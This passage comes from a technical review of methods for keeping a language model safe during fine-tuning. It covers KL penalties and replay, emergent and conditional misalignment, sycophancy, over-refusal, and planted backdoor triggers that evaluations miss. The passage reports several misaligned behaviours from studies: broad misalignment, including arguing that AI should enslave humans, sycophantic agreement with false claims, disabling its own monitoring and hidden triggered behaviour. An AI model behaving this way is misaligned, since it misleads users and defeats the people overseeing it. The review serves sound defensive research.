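| 100% | SafeHold | Five code-capable models | 52.0% | 95.1% | 23.1% | no task |

The rows for harmless data, which are the ones that matter to the clinic, have the least evidence behind them. SafeGrad and SafeHold have no reported harmful rates for such data. In the PACT experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on news topics raised the harmful rate by only one point, so there was almost no increase to prevent. PACT brought the rate to one point below its level before fine-tuning, but it lost 2.3 of the 7.7 points of accuracy that fine-tuning had added.

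How much safety a model can lose depends partly on its earlier training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two versions of a model, one trained on ordinary web text late in pretraining and the other on safety-related text. Both then learned to find greatest common divisors through reinforcement learning, and both reached about 59% accuracy. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text version and by 6.1 points in the safety-text version.

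Fine-tuning on maths made four of the five models worse at maths, and average accuracy fell from 78.5% to 68.6%. The adaptive penalty kept the models closer to the originals, which preserved some of the skill that training was destroying. Its 3.6-point gain therefore doesn't show that the constraint never hurts task performance. A task that the original models do badly would be a fairer test.

Comparisons between rows from different papers are unreliable because the test requests and judges vary. The PACT rows use requests from HarmBench, the SafeGrad rows use requests from BeaverTails, and the SafeHold rows use malicious coding tasks. The rest use the harmful instructions from the 2023 fine-tuning experiments with Alpaca, or a 300-item version of them. Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier, scored the responses for SafeGrad and PACT, while general language models scored the others.

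Two later papers used the constrained objective as a baseline on Llama-3.1-8B and got very different results on HarmBench requests. Wang and colleagues report a harmful rate of 78.5%, while *Learning to Stay Safe* reports 5.0%. Wang and colleagues trained with LoRA on 5,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, whereas the other paper fully fine-tuned on 300 harmful examples. These differences may explain the gap, so the results need not conflict, but neither figure alone is a reliable guide to how well the method works.

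The measured rate of harmful responses can also vary with the test prompts, even when the judge and the model stay the same. After training with the constrained objective on maths with 10% harmful data, a Qwen2.5-7B model responded harmfully to 10.9% of requests from StrongREJECT, another standard set, and 80.0% of those from HarmBench.

Within each paper, the newer method usually beats the constrained objective. PACT had a lower harmful rate on HarmBench in every comparison, and the adaptive penalty cut the average harmful rate on mixed Alpaca data from 7.4% to 3.9%. The papers on SafeGrad, PACT, the adaptive penalty and SafeHold don't compare their methods with one another, so the four can't be reliably ranked.

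### What the fine-tuner must know about harm

When a method needs a list of harmful prompts, whoever writes the list partly decides what the method counts as harmful. The constrained objective needs no such list. It uses only the clinic's dialogues, the original model, and the assumption that safety lies in the first five tokens of a response. That assumption fits Llama-2-7B-Chat well, but it might not fit a model whose safety training also affects later tokens.

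Yi and colleagues' method needs between 10 and 100 harmful prompts. The penalty applies to those prompts, but the target responses still come from the original model. If the original answers one of the prompts, training encourages the new model to keep answering it. PACT needs harmful prompts to find its safety tokens. It also needs the base model that the chat model was made from, which some developers never release.

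The adaptive penalty depends on a classifier, and therefore on the harm labels in the 11,332 examples assembled to train it. The original model wrote the refusals in these examples, with a stricter instruction if it failed to refuse at first. The refusals only help define the classifier's training set, and the fine-tuned model never trains on them. Another version that replaces the classifier with a language model judging responses performs about equally well.

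A classifier can miss harmful training data that looks innocent. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on 100 examples that trained it to call itself an absolutely obedient agent. Its rate of harmful responses rose from 3.4% to 22.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, and to 16.0% with the adaptive penalty. Mistaking harmless data for harmful data would hurt the clinic more. If the classifier rated the clinic's dialogues about overdoses as risky, the penalty would keep the assistant closest to the original model on some of the calls where the clinic most wants it to improve.

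SafeHold uses the most material from outside the model, since both the eight prompts and the wording of the refusal come from the paper. A clinic that used it would train its assistant to turn people away with a stock reply, even if the original model would have suggested a crisis line.

### Whether the models refuse too much

Of the researchers who developed these methods, only Tian and colleagues measured over-refusal directly. They used 249 harmless requests from XSTest, many of which sound dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. The SafeHold models refused 2.7% of these requests on average, while the original models refused 4.3%.

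The low over-refusal rate is uncertain. Halving the weight on the written refusal raised over-refusal to 13.3%, and doubling it raised over-refusal to 15.7%. The comparison used a single random seed, so the lower rate between these two settings may be partly due to chance. Tian and colleagues also report that models trained on harmful data with no defence refused 59.0% of the harmless requests but complied with 95.1% of the harmful ones, which is hard to explain.

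The other papers report task accuracy or general helpfulness but don't test for over-refusal. Both scores can stay high while an assistant starts refusing harmless questions, such as the nurse's question about paracetamol. An over-refusal test matters most for SafeGrad, because its penalty applies only to harmful prompts, and a similar penalty made a model over-refuse in experiments by Alssum and colleagues.

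*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a possible remedy. The method trains a model to refuse harmful prompts under attack, and adds a KL penalty that keeps it close to the original model on harmless prompts to prevent excessive refusals. It is meant to make models safer than they were, but the clinic could add the same penalty to any of the losses above.

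## Do they keep broader good conduct when the training data pushes against it?

Models trained this way mostly keep their broader good conduct in the tests researchers have run. A KL penalty toward the original model prevents most of the broad bad behaviour that harmful training data would cause, and replaying the original model's responses prevents much of it. The protection depends on the reference prompts, though, and in one experiment it disappeared when training continued without the penalty. Most of the tests also cover only answers to a few open-ended questions.

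### Emergent misalignment

A model that refuses harmful requests can still behave badly when asked an innocent question. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on harmful examples from one narrow domain.

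The clinic could train on harmful examples by accident. If a former receptionist routinely told parents to double the dose of ibuprofen, several hundred of the 5,000 dialogues might contain dangerous advice. Bad medical advice is one of the standard datasets researchers use to produce emergent misalignment.

The effect can sometimes be avoided. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied 12 open models and found that it appears late in training, when the model has nearly finished learning its task. In the paper's medical experiments, stopping early prevented untruthfulness from spreading in 67% of cases. The clinic could therefore stop training once its triage results level off, without giving anything up. The remaining third of cases would still need another defence.

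### Teaching bad medical advice and nothing else

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, tried to train a chat model to give bad medical advice but behave normally on every other subject. This is a demanding test because the training data pushes the model toward bad conduct, and the constraint has to keep that conduct from spreading beyond medical advice.

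After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. The researchers first tried mixing in good advice on other subjects, but the model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. At a dilution of one to twelve, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had barely learned the task.

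A KL penalty worked much better. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a counterpart with the same structure on another subject, such as finance, and gave it both a good and a bad answer. Training combined the ordinary loss on bad medical advice with the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models on the counterparts. A model trained this way could give bad medical advice up to 65% of the time without giving any misaligned answers to the general questions.

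A penalty that is too weak can give equally good test results. Some models trained with a smaller coefficient also gave no misaligned answers at first, but misalignment appeared on general questions when the researchers scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights. These models had learned the broad behaviour, and the penalty had only weakened it enough for the original tests to miss it. Models trained with a stronger penalty passed the same check. A clinic that uses LoRA could run this check by raising $s$ in $W + sBA$ and repeating its tests.

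The researchers also took models that had learned only to give bad medical advice, removed the penalty and trained them further on the same data. The models became broadly misaligned. A clinic that adds dialogues every month should therefore keep the penalty in every round, at least if it can't be sure the new dialogues are sound.

Soligo and colleagues explain the relapse by comparing the two solutions that training can reach. The broad solution achieves a lower loss on the medical data with a smaller change to the weights. It is also more stable, since random noise added to the learned weights raises its loss more slowly. The penalty steers training away from the broad solution, and once the penalty is gone, ordinary training leads back to it.

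The researchers have a tentative explanation for why a model would fit bad medical advice better by being bad at everything. They suggest that a model which misbehaves only on medical questions must first recognise them, and that the training loss penalises rare confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a broadly bad model gives every training answer a probability of 0.90. A narrowly bad model gives 95 answers in 100 a probability of 0.95, but it misclassifies the other five questions, perhaps about jaw pain, as dentistry and gives their bad answers only 0.01. The narrowly bad model's average probability is slightly higher, at 0.903, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.95 × ln(1/0.95) + 0.05 × ln(1/0.01), or 0.28, compared with ln(1/0.90), or 0.11, for the broadly bad model. This explanation fits the measurements, but it remains a hypothesis.

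The account may not apply to every kind of data. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets represent misalignment along nearly the same internal direction, which suggests a single broad solution. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found the same for datasets of advice. In Olmo-3.1-32B, however, the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were practically unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.04. The clinic's dialogues are mostly advice, where the two papers' results agree.

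### Making 300 examples go further

Soligo and colleagues could generate as many counterparts as they liked. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, asked what a fine-tuner can do with about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless responses. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and compared seven defences:

- mixing the examples into the training data, with or without extra weight
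- a KL penalty toward the original model on the examples
- a penalty on changes in the model's internal activations on the examples
- gradient projection, which removes the part of each task update that lies along the gradient of the examples
- direct preference optimisation, using pairs of better and worse responses
- Safe LoRA, which restricts weight changes using the difference between the base and chat models
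- O-LoRA, which keeps the weight changes for the task and the examples in separate subspaces

Every method traded some learning of the task for better general conduct. The KL penalty and direct preference optimisation offered the best trade-offs. Mixing in the examples left the model's general conduct slightly worse than adding nothing. Giving the examples extra weight improved its conduct but reduced how much of the task it learned.

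The KL penalty and the mixing used the same text, but the responses in it did not come from Qwen3-8B. As in the Verilog experiment, imitating another source's text worked worse than matching the original model's probabilities on it. Some of the responses also weren't especially good, because they came from a preference dataset, where the preferred response only has to be better than the alternative. One of the researchers has said it would be valuable to repeat the comparison with responses sampled from the original model. Until someone does, the result is evidence against using another source's examples, but it provides little evidence about replay.

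The second experiment is closer to the clinic's situation because nothing in the training data was wrong. Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed one and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was always right, so the assistant always agreed.

The model became better at arithmetic but also more sycophantic. It confirmed users' false claims about greatest common divisors, other mathematics, capital cities and medical advice, even when it answered the same question correctly without the claim. The effect was stronger in mathematics than on the other two subjects. The clinic's dialogues could easily have the same flaw. If patients nearly always have their appointment times right, hundreds of replies in the training data will begin with "Yes, that's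 right", and the assistant may say the same to a father who has the wrong dose.

As a remedy, the researchers used examples in which the assistant corrects false claims about capital cities. The KL penalty and the penalty on internal activations both looked promising, and gradient projection had the best combination of arithmetic and honesty. But the results varied too much across six training runs to rank the methods.

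### How close the reference prompts must be

The choice of examples limited all of these methods. Only examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on questions about that topic.

In a toy experiment, Azarbal and colleagues taught a Gemma model to assign a colour to a point based on its position and a trigger word. The words came from seven categories: objects, animals, foods, actions, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings. The model learned the rule perfectly, including for words it had not seen. They then trained it on new colours for positive emotions only, and its accuracy in every other category fell to zero.

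Next they repeated that training with a few examples of the old behaviour mixed in. Examples for a single word from another category usually preserved accuracy on that word and little else, so examples about "pizza" did not preserve accuracy on "burger". With examples for five words from one category, accuracy recovered within that category and began to improve in others. Negative emotions, the category closest in meaning to the one that had changed, recovered most slowly, and examples from it rarely helped the other categories. Random strings recovered after a single word. Their distance from emotions may not be the only reason, because they followed a different colour rule from the start.

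The toy experiment didn't use a KL penalty, and its rule about coloured points is very different from medical ethics. Still, the experiment suggests that the behaviour most similar to the new training is the hardest to protect, so the clinic's questions about overdoses and drug interactions need many reference prompts of their own.

Two studies without a KL penalty help show where else the clinic should place its prompts. Li and colleagues measured how far 822 chat prompts lay from the harmful training data in the original model's internal activations. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's response tended to be, with an average rank correlation between distance and malice of −0.73 across 12 model-dataset combinations. Since the distances come from the original model, the clinic could compute them before training and pick prompts close to the harmful data, where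 the risk is highest.

Closeness depends more on the task than on the subject. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained models on bad responses from one combination and tested them on all twelve. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task on another subject than to another task on the same subject. Training on bad medical advice is therefore more likely to spoil a model's financial advice than its summaries of medical articles. This may partly explain why Soligo and colleagues succeeded, since the counterparts they used were requests for advice on other subjects. The clinic's reference prompts should include questions about money, law and sport, even though patients are unlikely to ask them.

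### A penalty and replay on the same datasets

Kaczér and colleagues offer the most direct comparison between a KL penalty and replay. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmful datasets: insecure code, bad legal advice, bad medical advice and bad security advice. They then gave each model 24 open-ended prompts (eight questions in three formats). GPT-4o-mini scored every response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and the researchers counted a response as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

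The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses for each dataset. The last column is the percentage of incoherent responses, averaged over the four.

| Training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| No defence | 4.01 | 25.29 | 19.75 | 26.25 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty on the harmful data | 0.38 | 2.21 | 1.58 | 2.04 | 1.3 |
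| Replay of the original's responses, 5% | 0.79 | 2.54 | 4.50 | 1.63 | 12.9 |
| Replay of the original's responses, 20% | 0.67 | 1.33 | 4.92 | 0.63 | 14.5 |
| A public dataset's responses, 5% at random | 0.58 | 2.33 | 4.42 | 1.38 | 18.5 |
| A public dataset's responses, 5% selected | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.48 | 1.26 | 13.4 |

The paper's summary table lists the results for 20% replay as those for 5%, so the figures here come from its detailed results, which separate the two. Each number comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The paper itself gives 2.21% in one place and 2.96% in another for the KL penalty on legal data with the same coefficient.

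The KL penalty removed between 90% and 92% of the misalignment on each dataset. Replay did about as well on law and security but less well on medicine. The same weakness appeared in a 32-billion-parameter version of the model, where 5% replay left 11.4% of responses misaligned after medical training, compared with 2.5% for the KL penalty and 35.4% without a defence. Raising replay to 50% reduced the share of misaligned responses after medical training to about 0.6% in both models.

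The methods differ more clearly in coherence. Training on the harmful data made almost a fifth of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses incoherent, and only the KL penalty prevented this. An incoherent response can't count as misaligned, so a method could appear safer just because it makes more responses incoherent. Adding the public dataset's responses carries some of that risk. When the researchers added enough of them to equal 20% of the harmful data, 29.6% of the model's responses were incoherent, about twice the rate with the same amount of replay.

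For Kaczér and colleagues, even about 270 randomly chosen public responses sharply reduced misalignment, whereas a similar number did nothing for Azarbal and colleagues. The quality and range of the examples probably account for much of the difference. Kaczér and colleagues drew theirs from WildGuardMix, which covers many subjects, and Azarbal and colleagues also had more success when they mixed in a more varied dataset. Azarbal and colleagues also set a stricter standard, counting any response that scored below 80 as misaligned. It is harder to explain why mixing five parts good advice with one part bad failed for Soligo and colleagues.

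The selected examples in the last row gave the lowest misalignment on every dataset except security, where 20% replay did better. To choose them, Kaczér and colleagues deliberately trained several misaligned models, none of them on the dataset that the examples were meant to defend against. They scored each public example by

$$s = \frac{L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{orig}} + \varepsilon}$$

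where $L_{\text{mis}}$ is the misaligned models' average loss on the response, $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's loss, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant that stops very small losses from dominating. A response with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5. High scores mark responses that the original model finds natural and the misaligned models find strange.

Many of the top examples were refusals, and training on them made the model less coherent on ordinary questions, so the researchers filtered them out. That filter removes the examples that would have helped the clinic keep its model's refusals. In this method, the original model helps choose the examples, but the model being trained learns to imitate the dataset's responses.

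### What happens to the bad advice itself

Kaczér and colleagues also tested the models on the subject they were trained on. With no defence, the medical model gave bad advice in 51.7% of its responses to new medical questions. The rate was 54.0% with 5% replay and 35.8% with the KL penalty. The researchers consider this reduction a drawback, because the penalty kept the model from learning the training data, and they found that it also blocked learning on some harmless tasks. A clinic whose training dialogues contained a few hundred wrong doses would welcome the reduction, but an assistant that gives bad advice in about a third of its responses is still dangerous.

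Soligo and colleagues applied their penalty only to subjects other than medicine, so bad medical advice remained as high as 65%. Kaczér and colleagues computed theirs on the harmful data, so it discouraged both the narrow behaviour and general misalignment. Raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.1 to 0.3 cut general misalignment to 0.08% or less on every dataset and bad medical advice to 6.6%.

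A penalty computed only on medical questions also reduces misalignment on other subjects, possibly because it favours narrow misalignment over broad misalignment. Soligo and colleagues found that, even on medical questions, their broadly misaligned models were about twice as far from the original, in KL divergence, as their narrowly misaligned ones.

A penalty on the model's internal features may be better at preventing broader misalignment while preserving the trained behaviour. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified 20 features inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that control misaligned behaviour, and penalised any increase in them relative to the original model. Across six domains, this cut emergent misalignment by 93% and reduced the trained behaviour by only 4%, a better trade-off than they got from a KL penalty. But misalignment gradually returned when they trained for more epochs,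 apparently because other features came to serve the same purpose.

### Misalignment that ordinary questions miss

Replay can also hide misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and the model's own responses to everyday prompts. On the usual questions, at most about 2% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the researchers used a system prompt to request answers as Python strings, which resemble the coding data, 31.2% of answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mix.

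The trigger can be a harmless topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

This is a problem for the clinic, because its training dialogues probably all start with the same system prompt about front-desk duties. If they contain bad advice, that prompt could become the trigger. Tests without the prompt would then find nothing wrong, even though patients would always use the assistant with the prompt in place. Dubiński and colleagues tested data mixing, further training on good data afterwards, and changes to the training prompts, but not a KL penalty. A penalty acts directly only on its reference prompts, so the clinic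 should put its system prompt at the start of many of them.

### Which kinds of conduct the tests cover

Most of these results come from asking the model for opinions and casual advice, such as what it would wish for, how to make money quickly, what it thinks about gender roles, and which historical figures it would invite to dinner. The answers can reveal general attitudes like cruelty, prejudice and a desire for power. Each test is a single exchange, so the tests don't show how the model behaves in a long conversation or when it can act on its own.

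Other kinds of conduct can change in a different direction. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same sort of questions, along with TruthfulQA and two scenarios, one where a model could disable its own monitoring and one where it could frame a colleague. Training GPT-4.1 on correct medical or financial advice before the harmful data made it less willing to disable the monitoring than a model without this earlier training, but also less truthful. They didn't test a KL penalty, and none of the four studies that tested one used such scenarios.

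The clinic would also want to know whether its assistant admits booking mistakes, keeps one patient's details from another, and avoids pushing people toward paid treatment. None of these studies tested those behaviors. Of the behaviors they did test, sycophancy is the closest to the clinic's daily work, since a nurse may well ask the assistant to confirm a wrong dose. But the evidence on preventing it comes from one small model trained on arithmetic.

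## When does staying close to the original block the change the fine-tuner wants?

Staying close to the original model blocks a wanted change when the original confidently gives a different response to the same prompts. Its outputs don't show that a disclaimer is optional or that a refusal is essential, so a uniform penalty makes both harder to change. The fine-tuner has to specify which behaviors are optional and which are essential.

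In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on maths and programming and measured changes in 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy. Of the 60 combinations of model and behaviour, 28 moved in the preferred direction and 30 in the other. For two of the models, they then added a KL(new‖original) penalty with increasing weight. At a weight of 0.5, the average change fell from 4.68 points to 2.29, and the penalty pulled scores back toward the original model's whether fine-tuning had made them better or worse.

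### Tests on harmless tasks

To expose this problem, Kaczér and colleagues gave the arithmetic operators new meanings and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to simplify expressions step by step. In the mildest version, + and × trade places, so 4 + 2 is 8. A harder version also swaps − and ÷, and the hardest rotates the meanings of all four operators in a cycle. They also tested questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, and used reinforcement learning to train a smaller Qwen model on GSM8K school maths. The penalty's coefficient was 0.1 throughout. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

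| Task | Original | Ordinary training | KL penalty | 5% public safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual operators | 40.82 | 37.00 | 48.20 | 35.90 |
| + and × swapped | 0.00 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 28.52 |
| Two pairs swapped | 1.00 | 34.30 | 1.00 | 35.10 |
| All four changed | 0.00 | 37.68 | 0.00 | 38.17 |
| Faroese questions | 0.00 | 41.60 | 44.55 | 40.90 |
| GSM8K | 66.33 | 90.66 | 87.66 | 91.30 |

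With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the altered operators. On Faroese, it did slightly better than with ordinary training. The gain is from a single run, but five runs of ordinary training had a standard deviation of only 0.71 points, so it is probably more than chance. The three-point loss on GSM8K is about as large as the spread between runs. Stronger penalties lowered GSM8K accuracy further, to 78.3% with a coefficient of 0.3 and 61.3% with 1.0, the latter below the untrained model's accuracy.

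The last column suggests that mixing in other data interferes much less. But the mixed-in responses came from a public dataset, and nobody ran these tasks with the original model's own responses.

### Why only the altered operators failed

The tasks differ in how much the original model has to change. Sorting responses into right and wrong gives a minimum for KL(new‖original), as sorting them into bad and acceptable did earlier. Raising accuracy on GSM8K from 66% to 91% takes at least 0.16 nats per response, because the original already solves most of the problems. If the original gives the altered answer one time in a million, raising that rate to 30% takes at least 3.5 nats.

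The original model scored zero on both the Faroese task and the altered arithmetic, but perhaps for different reasons. The answers to the Faroese questions are phrases in the passage, and the test accepts only an exact match, so the original may well have scored zero because it put the right words into a longer sentence. In that case the new model only had to learn to answer briefly, and brief answers would have been less improbable under the original than the altered arithmetic answers were.

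Even so, a score of zero is surprising. By the blend formula for KL(original‖new), a coefficient of 0.1 leaves the altered answer a probability of 91% at each conflicting token, or 75% over three such tokens. With KL(new‖original) and the same one-in-a-million starting point, those probabilities are about 69% and 32%. Either way, the model should have kept a good part of its accuracy. Perhaps the training code summed the penalty over tokens but averaged the task loss, which would make the penalty far stronger than a coefficient of 0.1 normally would. A clinic should therefore test a paper's coefficient on its own task before adopting it.

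Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, use the term "confident conflict" for a training token, like those in the altered answers, to which the model gives a low probability while being nearly certain of another. When they left the most extreme of these out of the loss, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot almost nothing, but it scored 65.6% on maths, compared with 68.3% before fine-tuning and 69.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. The most damaging tokens evidently also contain some of what the model needs to learn.

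Diao and colleagues' own method keeps such tokens but reduces their weight according to the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. If the model gives one token 99% and another 1%, training on that position has about 2% of its usual strength. They warn against using the method to correct outdated facts, since it would suppress the updates required for the correction.

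Adjusting the penalty automatically has the same weakness. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight. Nearly all the written working stayed the same, but the model's output had to change at a few critical tokens, and an ordinary KL penalty resisted those changes. The model learned much better when they scaled the penalty at each token by the original model's certainty, because the original's predictions were unusually uncertain at the critical tokens. But the original presumably gives 6 a high probability as the answer to 4 + 2, so the same scaling would leave the penalty on that answer at nearly full strength.

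### When a model runs out of room

Computing the penalty on other prompts removes the direct contradiction, but the model then needs enough capacity to hold both the new behaviour and the old. Marek and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch on English text, then fine-tuning them on Spanish with a KL penalty on text the models had generated themselves. A model with 6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter before fine-tuning, improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. Another of the same size, trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter before fine-tuning, got worse at English with every improvement in Spanish.

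This is probably because the second model had little capacity left. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for 6 million parameters. Every model they tried reached the target for Spanish with a weak penalty, but forgot a great deal of English. When the penalty was strong, the small or heavily trained models never reached the target, even after 100 passes over the data. Larger models that started with the same skill in English forgot less.

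It is hard to say where the clinic's model falls. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has a ratio of about 1,900 tokens per parameter, which is between the two extremes. But most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and the only one with a billion-parameter model, on Verilog, showed almost no forgetting with the penalty. Extra capacity also would not help with a true contradiction, because no model can answer both 6 and 8 to the same question unless something in the prompt indicates which answer is wanted.

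### A clinic that wants franker answers

Suppose a nurse asks for the ibuprofen dose for a 20 kg child. The original model replies that doses vary and suggests asking a pharmacist. The clinic wants its assistant to give the dose from the clinic's own guide, and 300 of its 5,000 dialogues show staff doing so.

A KL penalty on the clinic's dialogues works directly against those 300. If the original hedges 95% of the time and the staff never do, the blend formula gives a hedging rate of 9% at a coefficient of 0.1 and 48% at a coefficient of 1. The clinic can set a lower coefficient for these dialogues alone. Before training, it can also estimate the conflict from the probability the original gives to the start of each staff reply. The change would be easy if that probability were one in ten, but at one in a million it would resemble the altered operators.

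A penalty on separate prompts doesn't constrain the dosing replies unless those prompts include dosing questions. They probably do, since the clinic has good reason to include many questions about overdoses and drug interactions. The clinic should leave routine staff questions out of that set and keep those about covert poisoning or self-harm. If patients also use the assistant, the system prompt has to identify who is asking, so that the model can learn to answer nurses more frankly and keep the original's caution with everyone else.

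Having the original model rewrite the staff's answers can undo the change without anyone noticing. The model repeats the staff's figure correctly but adds its usual advice to ask a pharmacist. A check that compares only the numbers would accept this version. The clinic needs to reject rewrites that add a hedge and train on the staff's wording instead.

With replay, the outcome depends on the replay set's contents. If it includes 100 similar dosing questions with the original model's answers, and each counts as much as one of the 300 dialogues, the model learns to hedge about 24% of the time. Deleting those 100 examples removes the conflict. Replacing their responses with pharmacist-approved ones also removes it, and teaches the model how to handle questions the dialogues don't cover.

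Either remedy weakens the protection around dosing, and in the toy experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, the behaviour closest to the intended change was the hardest to preserve. For each question it exempts, the clinic should keep a closely related one in the set, such as a request for an amount of the same drug that would go unnoticed in someone's food.

### A tutor that needs stricter limits

A company that makes a homework tutor for ten-year-olds has the reverse problem. The original model will describe medieval torture in detail or explain how to mix a strong cocktail, but the company wants the tutor to decline and suggest asking a parent.

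If the training data covers only spelling and fractions, all three methods tend to preserve the original model's limits for adults. The company may not notice, because the tutor will still do well at both subjects. Lowering the penalty or exempting the cocktail question doesn't help, because nothing in the data teaches the stricter rule.

Adding examples of the rule creates a conflict like the clinic's. If the original declines the cocktail question 0.1% of the time and the tutor declines it 99% of the time, KL(new‖original) is 6.8 nats. The penalty would be the same for a model that went from helping with poisonings 0.1% of the time to 99% of the time. Having the original rewrite the examples is also risky, because if it sees a reply that declines to explain a cocktail but no reason for declining, it may explain the cocktail instead. A general replay set will also contain frank answers written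 for adults, which train the tutor to be frank.

So the company has to write the rule down. It can put the rule in the original model's system prompt, have that model answer the sensitive questions, and discard any answers that break the rule. It can then use the remaining answers as replay responses, without the rule in the prompt. For a KL penalty, it can compute the original model's probabilities with the rule in the prompt and the tutor's without it. Erichson and Dong's frozen teacher, which had a safety instruction in its prompt, worked in much the same way.

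This keeps the original's tone while changing its limits, provided the original follows the rule well. The company should also replay the original's ordinary answers to questions about wars, volcanoes and the human body, or the tutor may start refusing to help with history homework.

### How much this matters in practice

Some evidence suggests that staying close to the original model rarely conflicts seriously with the change a fine-tuner wants. Shenfeld and colleagues argue in *RL's Razor* that a new task usually has many good solutions, some of them close to the original model. Their later work on self-distillation fits this view. They taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended, and the self-distilled model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that used the new facts only indirectly,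 the scores were 98% and 80%. New facts like these add to what the original model would say without contradicting much of it.

But Shenfeld and colleagues had difficulty using the same method to change how a model responds, specifically to turn one that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning first.

Diao and colleagues found that a KL penalty removed more than half of the gain from fine-tuning on an ordinary task. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on maths solutions from a larger model, which raised its average score from 43.8% to 66.5%. With the penalty, it reached only 53.6%, and its general abilities ended up slightly worse than without it. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the penalty lowered the score by just 0.4 points, but training without it had added only 1.1.

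Researchers who use reinforcement learning also disagree about the penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists four papers that report better performance without it. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) agrees that a fixed reference hinders progress when the model needs to move away from it, but argues that removing the penalty is often unwise because the penalty helps prevent incoherent output. Across the models and methods that Chen and colleagues compared, the correlation between divergence from the original and forgetting was only 0.52, so a uniform penalty blocks some changes that would have done no damage.

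There is more reason for concern when the penalty applies to the task data, as it did with the altered operators. Kaczér and colleagues call the effect on real tasks an open question. None of these experiments tried to change one safety limit on purpose while keeping the others, so the clinic and the tutor company would have to test that themselves.

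## What can the original model's outputs not tell the fine-tuner?

The original model's outputs don't show which of its habits the developer intended and which are mistakes, so a fine-tuner who copies the outputs keeps both. The outputs are also a poor guide to situations that are new to the model, and short text samples don't show how it uses tools or behaves late in a long conversation.

### Flaws that a faithful copy keeps

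Suppose the model the clinic downloaded has four faults. It refuses the nurse's question about the toxic dose of paracetamol. It agrees with a father who confidently states the wrong dose of ibuprofen. It explains how to forge a prescription if the request is part of a story. It also recommends one brand of painkiller whenever a message contains a certain phrase, because someone with access to its training data planted that trigger.

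All three methods tend to preserve such faults along with the model's good habits. If the nurse's question is among the reference prompts, a KL penalty or replay trains the new model to keep refusing to answer it. Rewriting can add a fault to the clinic's own dialogues, for instance if the original model softens a receptionist's correction of the father. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral model, trained to match its original logits, kept complying with nearly half of harmful requests.

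The clinic would probably never see the trigger. If the phrase turns up in one message in 100,000, a random set of 2,000 reference prompts has about a 2% chance of containing it. If the set doesn't contain it, the original model's outputs look normal, and nothing in the training pushes the new model to stop responding to the trigger. The developer's documents are unlikely to help either. Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that a developer is unlikely to disclose objectionable behaviour such as a secret loyalty.

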